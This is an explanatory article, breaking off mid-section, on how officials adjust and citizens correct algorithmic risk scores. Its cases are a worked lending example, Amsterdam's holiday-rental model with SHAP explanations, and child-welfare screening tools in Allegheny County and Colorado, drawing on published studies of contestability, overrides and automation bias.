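# Letting officials adjust algorithmic risk scores and citizens correct the data behind them

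## Risk scores and the points at which people can change them

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person or case is to involve an outcome such as fraud, reoffending or loan default. Tax agencies use such scores to choose whom to audit, police forces and courts use them when deciding whom to detain, and lenders use them to decide whom to refuse. Most of the scores come from fairly simple statistical models, and every such model is wrong about some people. Many organisations therefore give people ways to change the result. The official who receives the score and decides or advises on the case may be able to alter the score or decide against it. The citizen whom the score describes may be able to correct the data behind it. Design researchers call either kind of function an interactive control, and they call a system contestable if it is open and responsive to dispute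 by the people it affects.

### From data to decision

A model calculates a risk score from recorded data about a person, such as past debts, tax returns and arrests. The organisation sets a threshold above which the system recommends or triggers an action, such as an audit or a refusal. An official then makes the decision, unless the organisation has left it to the software.

For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people in late 2016, mostly public servants and contractors who built or managed such models, in five OECD countries, not including the US. Staff had collected most of the data for other purposes, such as recording an arrest or calculating a tax bill, and might not know that a model depended on how they did it. Modellers then chose the inputs and the type of model. Teams at two tax agencies could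 have built neural networks but often decided against it, because colleagues accepted a model more readily when they could follow its logic. Many of the systems put into use were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs, or random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. One contractor, who scored gang members for a city's police force in connection with knife crime, cut the candidate inputs from 18,000 to 8. He and the police had agreed on a target accuracy of around 75% before the modelling began.

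The managers who commission a model have to set its threshold, or the modellers do if nobody else takes an interest. Setting it means choosing which mistakes to accept, and a single accuracy figure can hide that choice. A police modeller who forecast car accidents told Veale and colleagues that his system looked 100% accurate to senior managers, because very few of its 40 million records involved a crash. Its precision was 20%, so four out of five of its warnings were false alarms.

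People can intervene at four points. They can change the input data, after which the system recomputes the score (an input correction). They can change the score itself (an adjustment). They can keep the score but depart from the decision it recommends (an override). Or they can change the model, including its weights, threshold and training data. Citizens can seldom change more than the input data, and modellers and their managers usually control the model. Veale and colleagues describe a woman who phoned the police whenever her child was out after 10pm and usually called back half an hour later to say that everything was fine. A model trained on missing-person reports learned from her calls that children go missing at ten, and the modeller had to remove them from the training data by hand.

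### One false default, followed through

A hypothetical lender's model has one input, the number of defaults on the applicant's record. The model starts at −3 and adds 1.5 for each default to get a sum z. It then converts z into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The lender's threshold is 10%.

An applicant has never defaulted, but her record includes somebody else's default. Her sum is −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, her score is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18.2%, and the system recommends refusal. Without the false entry, her sum is −3 and her score is 4.7%, well below the threshold. The table shows four ways to get her the loan.

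| What someone does | This application | Her next application | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the false default (input correction) | 4.7%, recommended for approval | 4.7% | No change |
| Lowers the score to 5% by hand (adjustment) | 5%, recommended for approval | 18.2% | No change |
| Grants the loan despite the score (override) | 18.2%, approved anyway | 18.2% | No change |
| Halves the weight of a default to 0.75 (change to the model) | 9.5%, recommended for approval | 9.5% | Everyone with exactly one default now passes |

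All four remedies produce the same loan, but they affect later decisions differently. Deleting the entry corrects every later score that uses the record, including other lenders' scores, as long as the entry is deleted from the record they all draw on. If this lender corrects only its own copy, the error can return with the next download. An override corrects one decision. The false default remains in the record, so the next official to open the file sees 18.2% and has to discover the mistake again. An override can do more if the organisation logs it and somebody reads the log. Changing the model is the least targeted remedy here, because it helps the applicant only by treating everyone with one real default more leniently.

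Adjusting a score can help in some cases where correcting the data cannot. If the default is genuine, but the applicant fell behind while she was in hospital and has since paid everything back, there is nothing false to delete. Only someone who knows the circumstances and is allowed to act on them can help her. A justified correction may also leave the outcome unchanged. An applicant with one real and one false default scores 50%, and she still scores 18.2% after the false one is deleted. Citizens also have a reason to report false defaults but not missing ones, so the corrections they ask for will mostly lower scores.

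A score can be correct even if the applicant refused because of it would have repaid. At a default risk of 18.2%, the model estimates that about four in five such applicants will repay. Suppose one of those who would have repaid is refused, and the default on her record is genuine. Her data contain no error to correct and the model may be perfectly well calibrated, so her complaint is about the threshold for refusing applicants.

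The word "recourse" can also be confusing, because some computer scientists use it to mean a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs she controls, for instance by paying off a debt. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) discuss the objection that recourse in this sense assumes the decision was correct. When the data are faulty or incomplete, the remedy is to correct them. If an applicant's record wrongly shows a default, for example, advice on how to rebuild her credit would have her make up for something that never happened.

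### The 2022 framework

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller, Kortuem and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to say where such controls belong. Many ethical guidelines already asked for fair and accountable systems but left designers to work out what to build. Alfrink and colleagues searched an academic database for papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design and contestability (or a near synonym such as dispute or dissent) in the title, abstract or keywords. They then followed citations in both directions and ended up with 19 sources. They extracted passages describing concrete properties of a contestable system, grouped and labelled them, and diagrammed how the groups relate to the people involved. They arrived at five system features and six development practices, which range from limits set before anyone writes code to monitoring and outside oversight once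 the system is in use.

The five features are:

- **Built-in safeguards** limit what the system can do by itself. An outside body might run a second system, for example, and send every disagreement between the two to a person.
- **Interactive control** lets people intervene directly in the system's decisions.
- **Explanations** tell the citizen that a decision exists, how to contest it, and why the organisation thinks it a good one. A technical account of inputs and outputs does not meet this standard.
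- **Intervention requests** let the citizen, or someone acting for her, ask for human review.
- **Tools for scrutiny** are documents and performance figures with which outsiders can examine the whole system, separately from any one decision.

Interactive control is mainly for officials (the framework's "human controllers"), though in some cases citizens ("decision subjects") may have it too. Alfrink and colleagues borrow the idea of shared control from research on human-computer interaction, in which the final decision results from a kind of negotiation between the system and its user. The user may correct or override the system's decision, and the organisation may feed those corrections back into the model. Where the rules allow no override, Alfrink and colleagues propose that the user exert control indirectly, by adding contextual information to the data on which the decision rests. Alfrink's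 (2022) one-page diagram of the framework gives this as an example of interactive control, worded as supplementing "local contextual data".

How much this indirect control helps depends on whether the model or an official can use the added information, which the framework leaves open. Suppose the applicant attaches a letter from her bank confirming that the default is not hers. The letter can change the score if the model has an input for disputed defaults, and it can change the decision if an official reads it and has some discretion, but otherwise it has no effect. Veale and colleagues describe a case in which staff could use added context. Local intelligence officers reviewed maps of predicted burglaries and noted, for example, that the council had just changed the locks on a building. They then presented their own view of the situation at a weekly meeting with patrol officers and managers.

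Researchers disagree about whether citizens should have interactive controls at all. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) separates tools that let expert users explore and correct a system from the means by which affected people can appeal. It suggests that for some decisions it may be inappropriate for citizens to engage with the system directly, and that they need enough information to challenge the result and a process that works. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024) turns the framework into patterns of interaction in which both officials and citizens can negotiate a decision or override it. The two positions are closer on data than on decisions. A loan applicant probably knows better than anyone whether she defaulted, but she is a poor judge of whether she is a good risk, and few lenders would let her set her own score. Designers have sketched controls for officials and citizens for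 at least one real system, a model Amsterdam used to look for illegal holiday rentals.

The framework has little evidence on interactive control, which only five of its 19 sources deal with, compared with 14 for intervention requests. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that many of the papers in it did not rest on tested interventions, and that they had not yet tried the framework in practice. The framework also assumes decisions in which a person has time to intervene. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), a literature review published three years later, still found no formal definition of contestability in explainable AI and no concrete guidance for the people who have to provide it. The framework is therefore useful for identifying where a control could go, but it does not show whether giving one to officials or citizens would do any good.

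### When the person at the end changes nothing

Many organisations meet the demand for human control by having a person approve the final result. Alfrink and colleagues argue that this may not protect anyone from the system's errors, because the person may lack the authority or ability to base the decision on information beyond what the system supplied. In the lender's case, an official who sees only "18.2%, one default" cannot tell a false default from a real one. Another official may have the bank's letter but a manager who forbids departures from the score. A third could in principle investigate but has only three minutes for each file. In each case, a person approves the refusal, but the outcome is the same as if the software had decided alone.

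This is a token intervention, meaning a human step or a citizen's control that exists on paper but cannot change outcomes, or in practice does not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats such superficial oversight as common. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the operator must have a means to intervene in the system, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition goes beyond what Alfrink and colleagues ask for. It covers an official who could override and knows enough to do so, but whose employer rewards her for something else, such as speed. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), looks at competence and independence, among other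 things. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a follow-up by the group behind the framework, also cites a stricter view, that a human in the loop is not enough without a real exchange of arguments between official and citizen. By that standard, even a well-informed official with full authority falls short if she never hears from the applicant.

Even officials with the time, information and authority to change a score may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

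The same EDPS paper gives Durham, England, as an example of automation bias. Police officers there began in 2017 to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram study, because officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Stronger evidence would show how they behaved when it was wrong. Staff can also rely on a score too little. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that staff might use a score only when it matched their intuition, in which case it would not change their decisions.

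An official who departs from the score does not necessarily improve on it. Alfrink and colleagues accept that human intervention can be biased and can lead to worse results than full automation, and they recommend that organisations compare the two. This comparison is difficult because the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed, a problem known as selective labels. A lender, for example, finds out whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. Veale and colleagues report a related distortion in police data. After a tip-off, investigators looked for human trafficking at car washes, which they had hardly examined before, and a model built on the resulting reports then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

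## Amsterdam's holiday-rental model: ten designs for adjustable scores and correctable data

In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) tried out their 2022 framework on a risk model that Amsterdam had built to help find illegal holiday rentals. They asked professional designers to make the system easier to contest. The designers' sketches include controls that would let an official adjust a score and a resident correct the data behind it.

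### From a neighbour's report to a fine

Amsterdam is short of housing. Under the rules that applied to the model, residents could let their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and had to notify the city. Neighbours who suspected a breach could report the address. Marnix Bolkestein, head of the city's housing supervision department, hoped algorithms would reduce the work of finding suspicious homes and leave more time for inspections, according to DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020).

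Each new report triggered a calculation. According to *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the system looked up data on the residents (their dates of birth and when they moved in, for example), the building (floor area, number of rooms, rented or owned) and any related cases of illegal letting, including what investigators had found and whether the address had been reported anonymously. Alfrink's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, also lists gender and family composition, which the register entry does not. The city had trained the model, a random forest, on five years of cases, and used the average of its trees' predictions as the probability of illegal letting.

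A civil servant then looked at the report, the score and an explanation of the score, and decided whether to investigate. Enforcement officers would investigate, and an enforcement lawyer would decide whether there had been a violation. Fines ranged from €8,700 to €21,750. When the city announced the project in 2020, it said officials would give priority to any address that scored above 50%.

The model therefore affected only the order in which staff dealt with reports, but the city called that influence substantial. To keep staff from trusting the model too much, the city appointed someone to monitor it, wrote work instructions and held workshops on the risks of algorithms. City staff also checked whether the model treated groups unequally, and explained how they did so in the city's blog series *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*. A model can treat groups unequally even when every record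 is correct, so correcting individual records does not always solve the problem.

Amsterdam never piloted the system in full, which Alfrink and colleagues attribute to the pandemic and new legislation. Hosts now needed a permit and a registration number, and platforms such as Airbnb had to show the permit number in every listing (DutchNews.nl, 2025). The city could then search rental websites automatically instead of depending on neighbours' reports. The case description in Alfrink's dissertation says a pilot started in July 2020, but the register gives a start date of July 2022 and now lists the system as out of use. The designers worked from a description of the system, without a long record of its use.

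### What SHAP tells an official

The explanation beside each score came from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a score among the inputs, or features, that produced it. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the model's average score, adds the features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the score. This change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

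The Bakkers, an invented household, live in a large flat at number 1A. They let it for six nights while they were on holiday, and they notified the city. A neighbour heard suitcases on the stairs and reported the Bakkers. Years ago the city investigated the flat next door, 1B, for illegal letting, but somebody filed the case under 1A.

Suppose the model uses only two features, past cases and the size of the flat. Its average score is 30% for all reported addresses, 50% for those with a past case, 40% for large flats, and 64% for large flats with a past case. The Bakkers therefore score 64%.

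| Order in which SHAP adds the features | Past case | Large flat |
|---|---|---|
| Past case first | +20 (from 30 to 50) | +14 (from 50 to 64) |
| Large flat first | +24 (from 40 to 64) | +10 (from 30 to 40) |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +22 | +12 |

The average score and the two SHAP values add up to the Bakkers' score: 30 + 22 + 12 = 64. An official can see from these values that the past case raised the score most, but not that the case belongs to the neighbours, because a false entry gets the same SHAP value as a true one.

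She has to run the model again to find out how far the score would fall if someone removed the false case. SHAP attributes 22 points to that case, but removing it won't necessarily lower the score to 42%, because SHAP compares the Bakkers with the average reported address, and some of those addresses do have past cases. If large flats without a past case score 34%, the correction takes off 30 points.

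### Five workshops and ten concepts

Alfrink and colleagues held five three-hour workshops with a total of 18 designers at Dutch design agencies. They presented the rental system and handed out an infographic of the framework, which included interactive controls, requests for human review, tools for scrutiny, and monitoring. The designers sketched for 33 to 55 minutes, alone or together, then explained their ideas in a recorded discussion. They came up with ten concepts.

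Alfrink edited automatic transcripts of these explanations and labelled every statement about what a system would do or contain. He grouped the labels into mechanisms, such as interactive controls, and checked whether each already appeared in the infographic. He counted a mechanism as partly present in a concept if it came up only once or twice. His co-authors coded some of the material and reviewed his results, and the team sent a draft to the participants for comment. The table shows how often the mechanisms most relevant to scores and data appeared.

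| Mechanism | Fully present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive controls | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests for human review | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Explanations | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tools for scrutiny | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards against unreliable reports (new) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Notifications at each stage (new) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Six of the ten concepts had no interactive controls, even though the designers had just seen them in the infographic. Ways to request a review and explanations of the system were more common than ways to change a score. Even fewer concepts included monitoring, although Alfrink and colleagues point out that officials' adjustments would be a useful signal for it.

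These numbers are small and reflect what designers thought of in less than an hour. No residents or enforcement staff took part, and nobody built a working prototype. All five workshops used the infographic, so we can't know what the designers would have proposed without it. Alfrink and colleagues call themselves advocates of contestability and disclose that they had previously worked with the city and with some of the participants.

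Their main question was whether designers would come to see a public AI system as an "Agonistic Arena", an idea they took from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who regards conflict as productive and necessary in a democracy. They concluded that four of the nine mechanisms they discuss, including interactive controls, fit this idea, and that the designers had other metaphors in mind for the remaining five. They present those metaphors as their best assumptions. The study is good evidence that designers can think of such controls, but it was not designed to test whether the controls would work.

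### The Bakkers' case with both controls

Alfrink and colleagues compiled their account of interactive controls from four concepts, none of which contains all the steps.

The official's screen shows why the model flagged the address and how uncertain the prediction is. In the Bakkers' case, it might show that the trees in the forest give widely different predictions for the flat. The official checks the old case file, suspects it concerns 1B and lowers the score to 35%. She notes her reason, which the system stores under her name. If the city later fines the Bakkers, it must be able to reproduce the original 64% together with her review. Otherwise a lawyer who finds 35% in the file can't tell whether the figure came from the model or from a colleague. To reproduce the original score, the city would have to keep the data as they stood when the model scored the flat, and the version of the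 model that used them.

The city tells the Bakkers as soon as the model has scored the report. They can read the report and respond to it, but they can't see who sent it. They can also see the data about their home and correct any errors. Some designers imagined a personal web page for disputing a decision, and one concept had an "open desk", where a civil servant would explain the score, go through the data with the resident and possibly change the data. The Bakkers point out that the old case belongs to 1B. After the correction, the model gives them 34%, well under the 50% line. If an officer visits them anyway, they can read the officer's checklist during the visit and start an objection if they disagree with it.

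The official's adjustment would help the Bakkers about as much as their own correction, but only for this report, because the old case would stay on file under 1A.

The Bakkers' second defence is that they notified the city and let the flat for only six nights. This would not change their score, because the data listed in the register do not include the nights hosts have reported. So it helps them only if an official reads their reply.

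### Who checks a correction, and who abuses it

None of the published summaries of the ten concepts specifies who would verify a resident's correction. The difficulty of verifying it depends on the data. City staff can settle the confusion between 1A and 1B by checking their own case file. A resident can use documents to prove when she moved in, though the correction should go into the population register itself.

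The neighbour's report is the hardest to correct, because the neighbour and the Bakkers may disagree about what happened. Staff might need to inspect the flat to find out who is right, but the score was meant to help them decide which flats to inspect. This is less of a problem for a system that uses hosts' own paperwork. According to the Algorithm Register, The Hague uses permits and reported stays to select addresses for inspection, and an inspector reviews the results first. A host there can check the entries against what she filed.

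Several designers worried about dishonest neighbours. In one concept, staff would screen reports made by phone, and the model would consider who made a report and how many people have reported the same home, because people may report someone they are already quarrelling with. The designers paid less attention to dishonest hosts, who could abuse the same controls that help the Bakkers. Alfrink does mention strategic behaviour in his dissertation, as one argument against full transparency. He cites research on the business-review site Yelp, where some users who learned more about the algorithm changed their behaviour to suit it and others left.

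A landlord who lets a flat to tourists all year round would receive the same early notice as the Bakkers and could take down his listing before anyone visits. If the notice includes SHAP values, he can see which entries raise his score the most. He could then falsely claim that a past case at his address belongs next door, or register a cousin as a resident. If the system recalculates his score before anyone checks the claim, it may drop below 50%, sparing him a visit. The city would then be unlikely to discover the lie, and his case would not be among the investigated reports used to train later versions of the model.

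The city could prevent this by leaving the old score in force until someone verifies the correction, but then the Bakkers would have to wait too. It could also accept corrections immediately and inspect a random sample of the corrected addresses, which would catch some liars and show how common they are. Either way, staff would have to do work that the designs leave out.

An early warning can also be useful because some hosts will stop breaking the rules once they know that the city has noticed. One concept relies on this: it would let the person reported make amends, and the city would drop the matter if the neighbour was satisfied. That seems reasonable for a noise complaint, but it works less well for the housing shortage, because people looking for a home lose out when a host turns a flat into a holiday rental, and they have no say in the settlement.

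### Delay, effort and the case for preventing errors

A holiday let may last only a few days, so if the city gives a resident two weeks to respond before sending an officer, the tourists will often have left before the officer arrives. If it sends the officer straight away, the response comes too late to prevent the visit. Alfrink and colleagues see a similar gap in the designers' notifications, because it is unclear whether a resident who receives one could halt the procedure before its next stage. They also criticise the notifications for not starting a real exchange between resident and city. Each reply, phone screening and conversation at the open desk takes up staff time, which the model was supposed to save.

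Residents have to put in effort as well. One designer imagined someone who spends "a year trying to prove that you live on 1A and not on 1B", even though a wrong address is a simple factual error. Disputing how a model uses correct data is harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines explanations that tell people which change in their data would have changed the decision. Such explanations can show someone how to get a better result next time, but people often need legal, statistical or specialist knowledge to recognise one as evidence that the decision was wrong. The paper also warns that the organisation has its own interests and may choose explanations that give people few grounds to challenge the decision.

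The same applies to SHAP values. Mrs Bakker can spot a past case that isn't hers, but she would find it much harder to show that the model gives too much weight to large flats, because she would need data about other people's homes.

The designers of one concept thought it better to avoid fining people wrongly than to let them correct the mistake afterwards, because correcting it takes a lot of effort even when a human reviewer is easy to reach. Checking the old case file before the model uses it would spare the Bakkers the whole procedure.

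However, better scores would prevent only some of the wrong fines. A high score led to an investigation, but people still had to find a violation before the city could impose a fine, and they could make mistakes even when the score was correct. In February 2020, the city had to withdraw €400,000 in fines for breaches of the rental rules because the highest Dutch court had ruled them illegal. Fines can also be lawful but disproportionate. The City of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledged in a memo that it had concentrated in previous years on smaller, often administrative violations.

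One concept features a host called Joke, who unintentionally breaks the rules by forgetting her registration number. Her data contain no error for her to correct, and an official who lowered her score would be hiding a real violation. The designers gave her instructions for fixing the violation, and an enforcement officer would step in only if she did not respond or disputed the decision. Four of the ten concepts, two of them only in part, would also vary the penalty with the scale of the violation or the host's circumstances.

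## Child-abuse hotlines: staff who override wrong scores

Child-protection agencies in the United States have years of records showing what officials do with risk scores they distrust. Amsterdam didn't use its model long enough to produce such evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff saw some wrong scores for well over a year because of a software fault, and researchers later identified those scores and how staff had responded to them.

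### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

A teacher, relative or neighbour who suspects child abuse or neglect can phone Allegheny County's hotline. A call screener takes down the report, looks up the family in the county's databases and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Staff call investigating a report "screening in" and not investigating it "screening out". In August 2016 the county began giving screeners and supervisors a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

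*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which the county used until November 2018. It combined two statistical models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report a child again within two years if the county screened her out. The other estimated the chance that the county would place her in foster care within two years if it screened her in. Each model turned its estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score that any child in the family had on either model. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15.

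A foster-care score of 18 or more for any child triggered a "mandatory screen-in", which supervisors, but not call screeners, could override by documenting their reasons. Between August 2016 and May 2018, 29.3% of the children about whom staff had a choice were flagged this way. Supervisors screened out 21% of the flagged children.

The tool used hundreds of items from records of earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. Staff complained that it gave too little weight to the call itself. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that even an allegation that a father had killed the mother in front of the children would not affect the score. The second version predicts only whether a child will be placed in foster care and no longer uses benefits records. The county was still using that version in 2022.

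### A database fault that lowered scores

The tool fetched its data while staff were handling the call, and some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen between August 2016 and December 2017. They excluded calls the county had to investigate by law, such as reports of sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation, because staff had no decision to make about them. This left 11,802 calls. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to allow a comparison.

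Suppose two families both show a score of 13. The first family's score is correct, but the second should have had an 18 and the query missed its earlier reports. Staff who only follow the score will screen in both kinds of family equally often. The table shows what staff actually did with scores between 11 and 15.

| Score on the screen (11 to 15) | Staff screened in | Families offered services after an investigation |
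|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff were about twice as likely to screen in a family whose score was too low, and investigators who visited these families were more likely to find that they needed help. Even when the foster-care score on screen was more than 12 points too low, staff screened in families that should have been flagged about as often as families that were.

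The result was less clear for scores that were too high. Staff treated them much like correct scores, except in the highest band. They screened in 66% of all families with a mandatory flag, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken flags, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

### When the false score was a mandatory flag

A later paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compares families with the same correct score rather than the same score on screen. Its regressions also control for the month, the call screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families whose on-screen scores were too low as for families whose on-screen scores were right.

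A lower displayed score should hardly make staff more likely to investigate, so the fault probably did not affect families at random. The affected families seem to have been in more trouble than even their correct scores suggested. Once staff had screened them in, their odds of being offered services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. Staff were apparently responding to something in the call or the records that neither the displayed score nor the correct one captured.

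The comparison is good evidence that staff did not blindly follow the tool. It doesn't show how much the wrong scores influenced them, because they might have screened in even more of these families if they had seen the correct scores. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not work out what the faulty tool would have shown for earlier calls. Researchers can also observe services after an investigation only for families whom staff chose to investigate, which is again the problem of selective labels.

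The evidence on false flags is the weakest, because the later paper found only 41 of them. Compared with similar unflagged families, wrongly flagged families had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated and were less likely to need services afterwards. The difference in investigations has a p-value of 0.02, above the paper's cut-off of 0.01. Fogliato and colleagues read the results as a hint of automation bias where overriding the score took the most effort.

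The earlier paper's 57% may not contradict this, because it comes from a different comparison. Staff may have screened in wrongly flagged families less often than other flagged families, but still more often than they would have without the flag. Also, if the 57% describes about 41 families, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap between 57% and 66% could be due to chance. The studies support a firm conclusion about scores that were too low, but only a tentative one about mandatory flags.

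Unlike the lender's official in the earlier example, staff in Allegheny knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which still showed the earlier reports correctly. Many had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the information and the experience helped, but their effects can't be separated in the data, and call screeners who have never worked without a score might do worse.

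The tool also showed no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but staff might also have found it so complete that they stopped opening the records. Without this list, they compensated for many wrong scores one family at a time, and the fault remained until the county discovered it.

### The gap between Black and white children

Overrides can also change who gets investigated. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They used the corrected scores to simulate this policy, so the database fault does not affect its results.

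| Share of all children in each group | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| The tool alone would have screened in | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Staff screened out against the tool | −22.3 points | −17.6 points |
| Staff screened in against the tool | +13.1 points | +19.5 points |
| Staff actually screened in | 61.8% | 52.8% |

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for the staff. (The paper's text gives 29.5 where the table has 19.5, but only 19.5 fits the totals.) Staff departed from the hypothetical policy of following the tool alone about equally often for Black children (35%) and white children (37%). But when they did, they mostly removed investigations of Black children, while for white children they added slightly more investigations than they removed.

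The 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide, so staff did not halve a racial gap that existed in the county. Before the county had the tool, staff screened in 52.5% of Black children and 41.2% of white children, a gap of 11.3 points. The actual gap fell only from 11.3 to 9 points, and Cheng and colleagues do not credit the tool with that fall, since the county's policies and the calls it received were changing too.

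The size of the hypothetical gap also depends on the threshold. Of the thresholds from 10 to 20, 15 gives the second-largest gap, although the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every one. Fogliato and colleagues counted calls instead of children, used the scores displayed on screen and set the threshold so that using the tool alone would lead to as many families being investigated as the staff's decisions did. They found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for the staff. The gap had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced, so on these figures human discretion kept it from growing.

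A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. If children in one group are more often in danger, equal rates would leave some of those children without help. Cheng and colleagues did not separate justified differences from unjustified ones.

The tool was more accurate than the staff, with 51.0% of its decisions correct compared with 46.5% of theirs. An investigation counted as correct if the child went into foster care within two years or somebody reported her again within two months. Screening out a report counted as correct if neither happened. This measure is seriously flawed because it counts an investigation as a mistake when staff arrange help for the family and nothing further goes wrong. The staff scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but that reflects the measure more than their judgment.

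### Why staff disagreed with the score

In July 2021 the same researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, such as whether there was food in the fridge or whether a parent was on drugs. Several of them thought foster care placement within two years was a poor guide to a child's current safety. Courts sometimes place teenagers in care because they have fallen out with their parents, and a family can be reported twice for unrelated reasons.

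Some of the overrides were easy to justify. One family had used behavioural health services more than 50 times and scored 20, the maximum. The caseworker wanted to screen out the referral because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. In another case, the tool recommended screening out a girl whose mother was allegedly withholding her psychiatric medicine. The caseworker considered the allegation serious, found an earlier report of the same kind and recommended an investigation.

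Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Black families have more such contact on average, so staff who corrected for this would narrow the racial gap without aiming to. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers did think about race, because they believed people report Black families too readily. Others said they ignored it.

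Staff gave these explanations in interviews three to five years after the decisions. They could also be wrong about the tool. One caseworker said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, but the version then in use had dropped benefits records. According to the county's documentation, under the model that did use them, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. One supervisor pointed out that other records associated with poverty could still raise a score, so the caseworker may have been right that the family on welfare would score higher, though not because of its benefits records.

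Staff had little time to weigh all this. During the same visits, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). After five years, many workers still found the tool a source of tension, partly because they felt pressure from the organisation over how to use it.

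### What Colorado caseworkers said when the score appeared

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of actual discussions, so it doesn't depend on memory as interviews do. The discussions took place in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers review reports together. The county had recently introduced its own tool, which also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. It let researchers film 52 meetings, and the 41 surviving recordings cover 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned teams to see the score or work without it. Teams with the score were told to discuss each report before looking at the number.

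Staff found scores in the middle of the range uninformative. One team that was unsure about a complicated report opened the tool, saw an 8 and learned nothing from it. Another caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were likely to be removed, which might have made a 12 more meaningful, but the teams discussed only the score.

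Teams paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but even these rarely changed a decision. When a score matched the team's view, they said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found nobody who questioned such a score. When it differed from their view, the team usually looked for a reason why the tool was wrong. This resembles what the justice ministry modeller feared, that staff would use scores only to confirm their intuition.

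Staff had some good reasons for overriding scores. The tool did not use information from the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a divorce had set off a parent's drinking. Other reasons were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this tool did not use those records. Few of them knew how it worked, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training material.

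A high score changed the outcome in only two of the 207 cases. In one, the team had been about to screen out a child with unexplained cuts, but looked at the cuts again because the score was 16. In the other, which involved an allegation of sexual abuse, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision.

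The teams plainly felt free to disagree with the tool, so the human control was real, but it is unclear whether the tool helped them. The recordings come from one county in the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew they were being filmed. The recordings also cannot show whether the team or the score was right when a team dismissed a score.

### Full discretion, measured in hospital visits

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested whether children fare better when staff can see a risk score that they are free to ignore. The randomised trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in another large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal. For the rest, the tool displayed no score. Families stayed in their original group if they were reported again. No score triggered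 a mandatory investigation, and teams did not have to open the tool, but the notes show that they opened it in at least 73% of the cases where a score was available.

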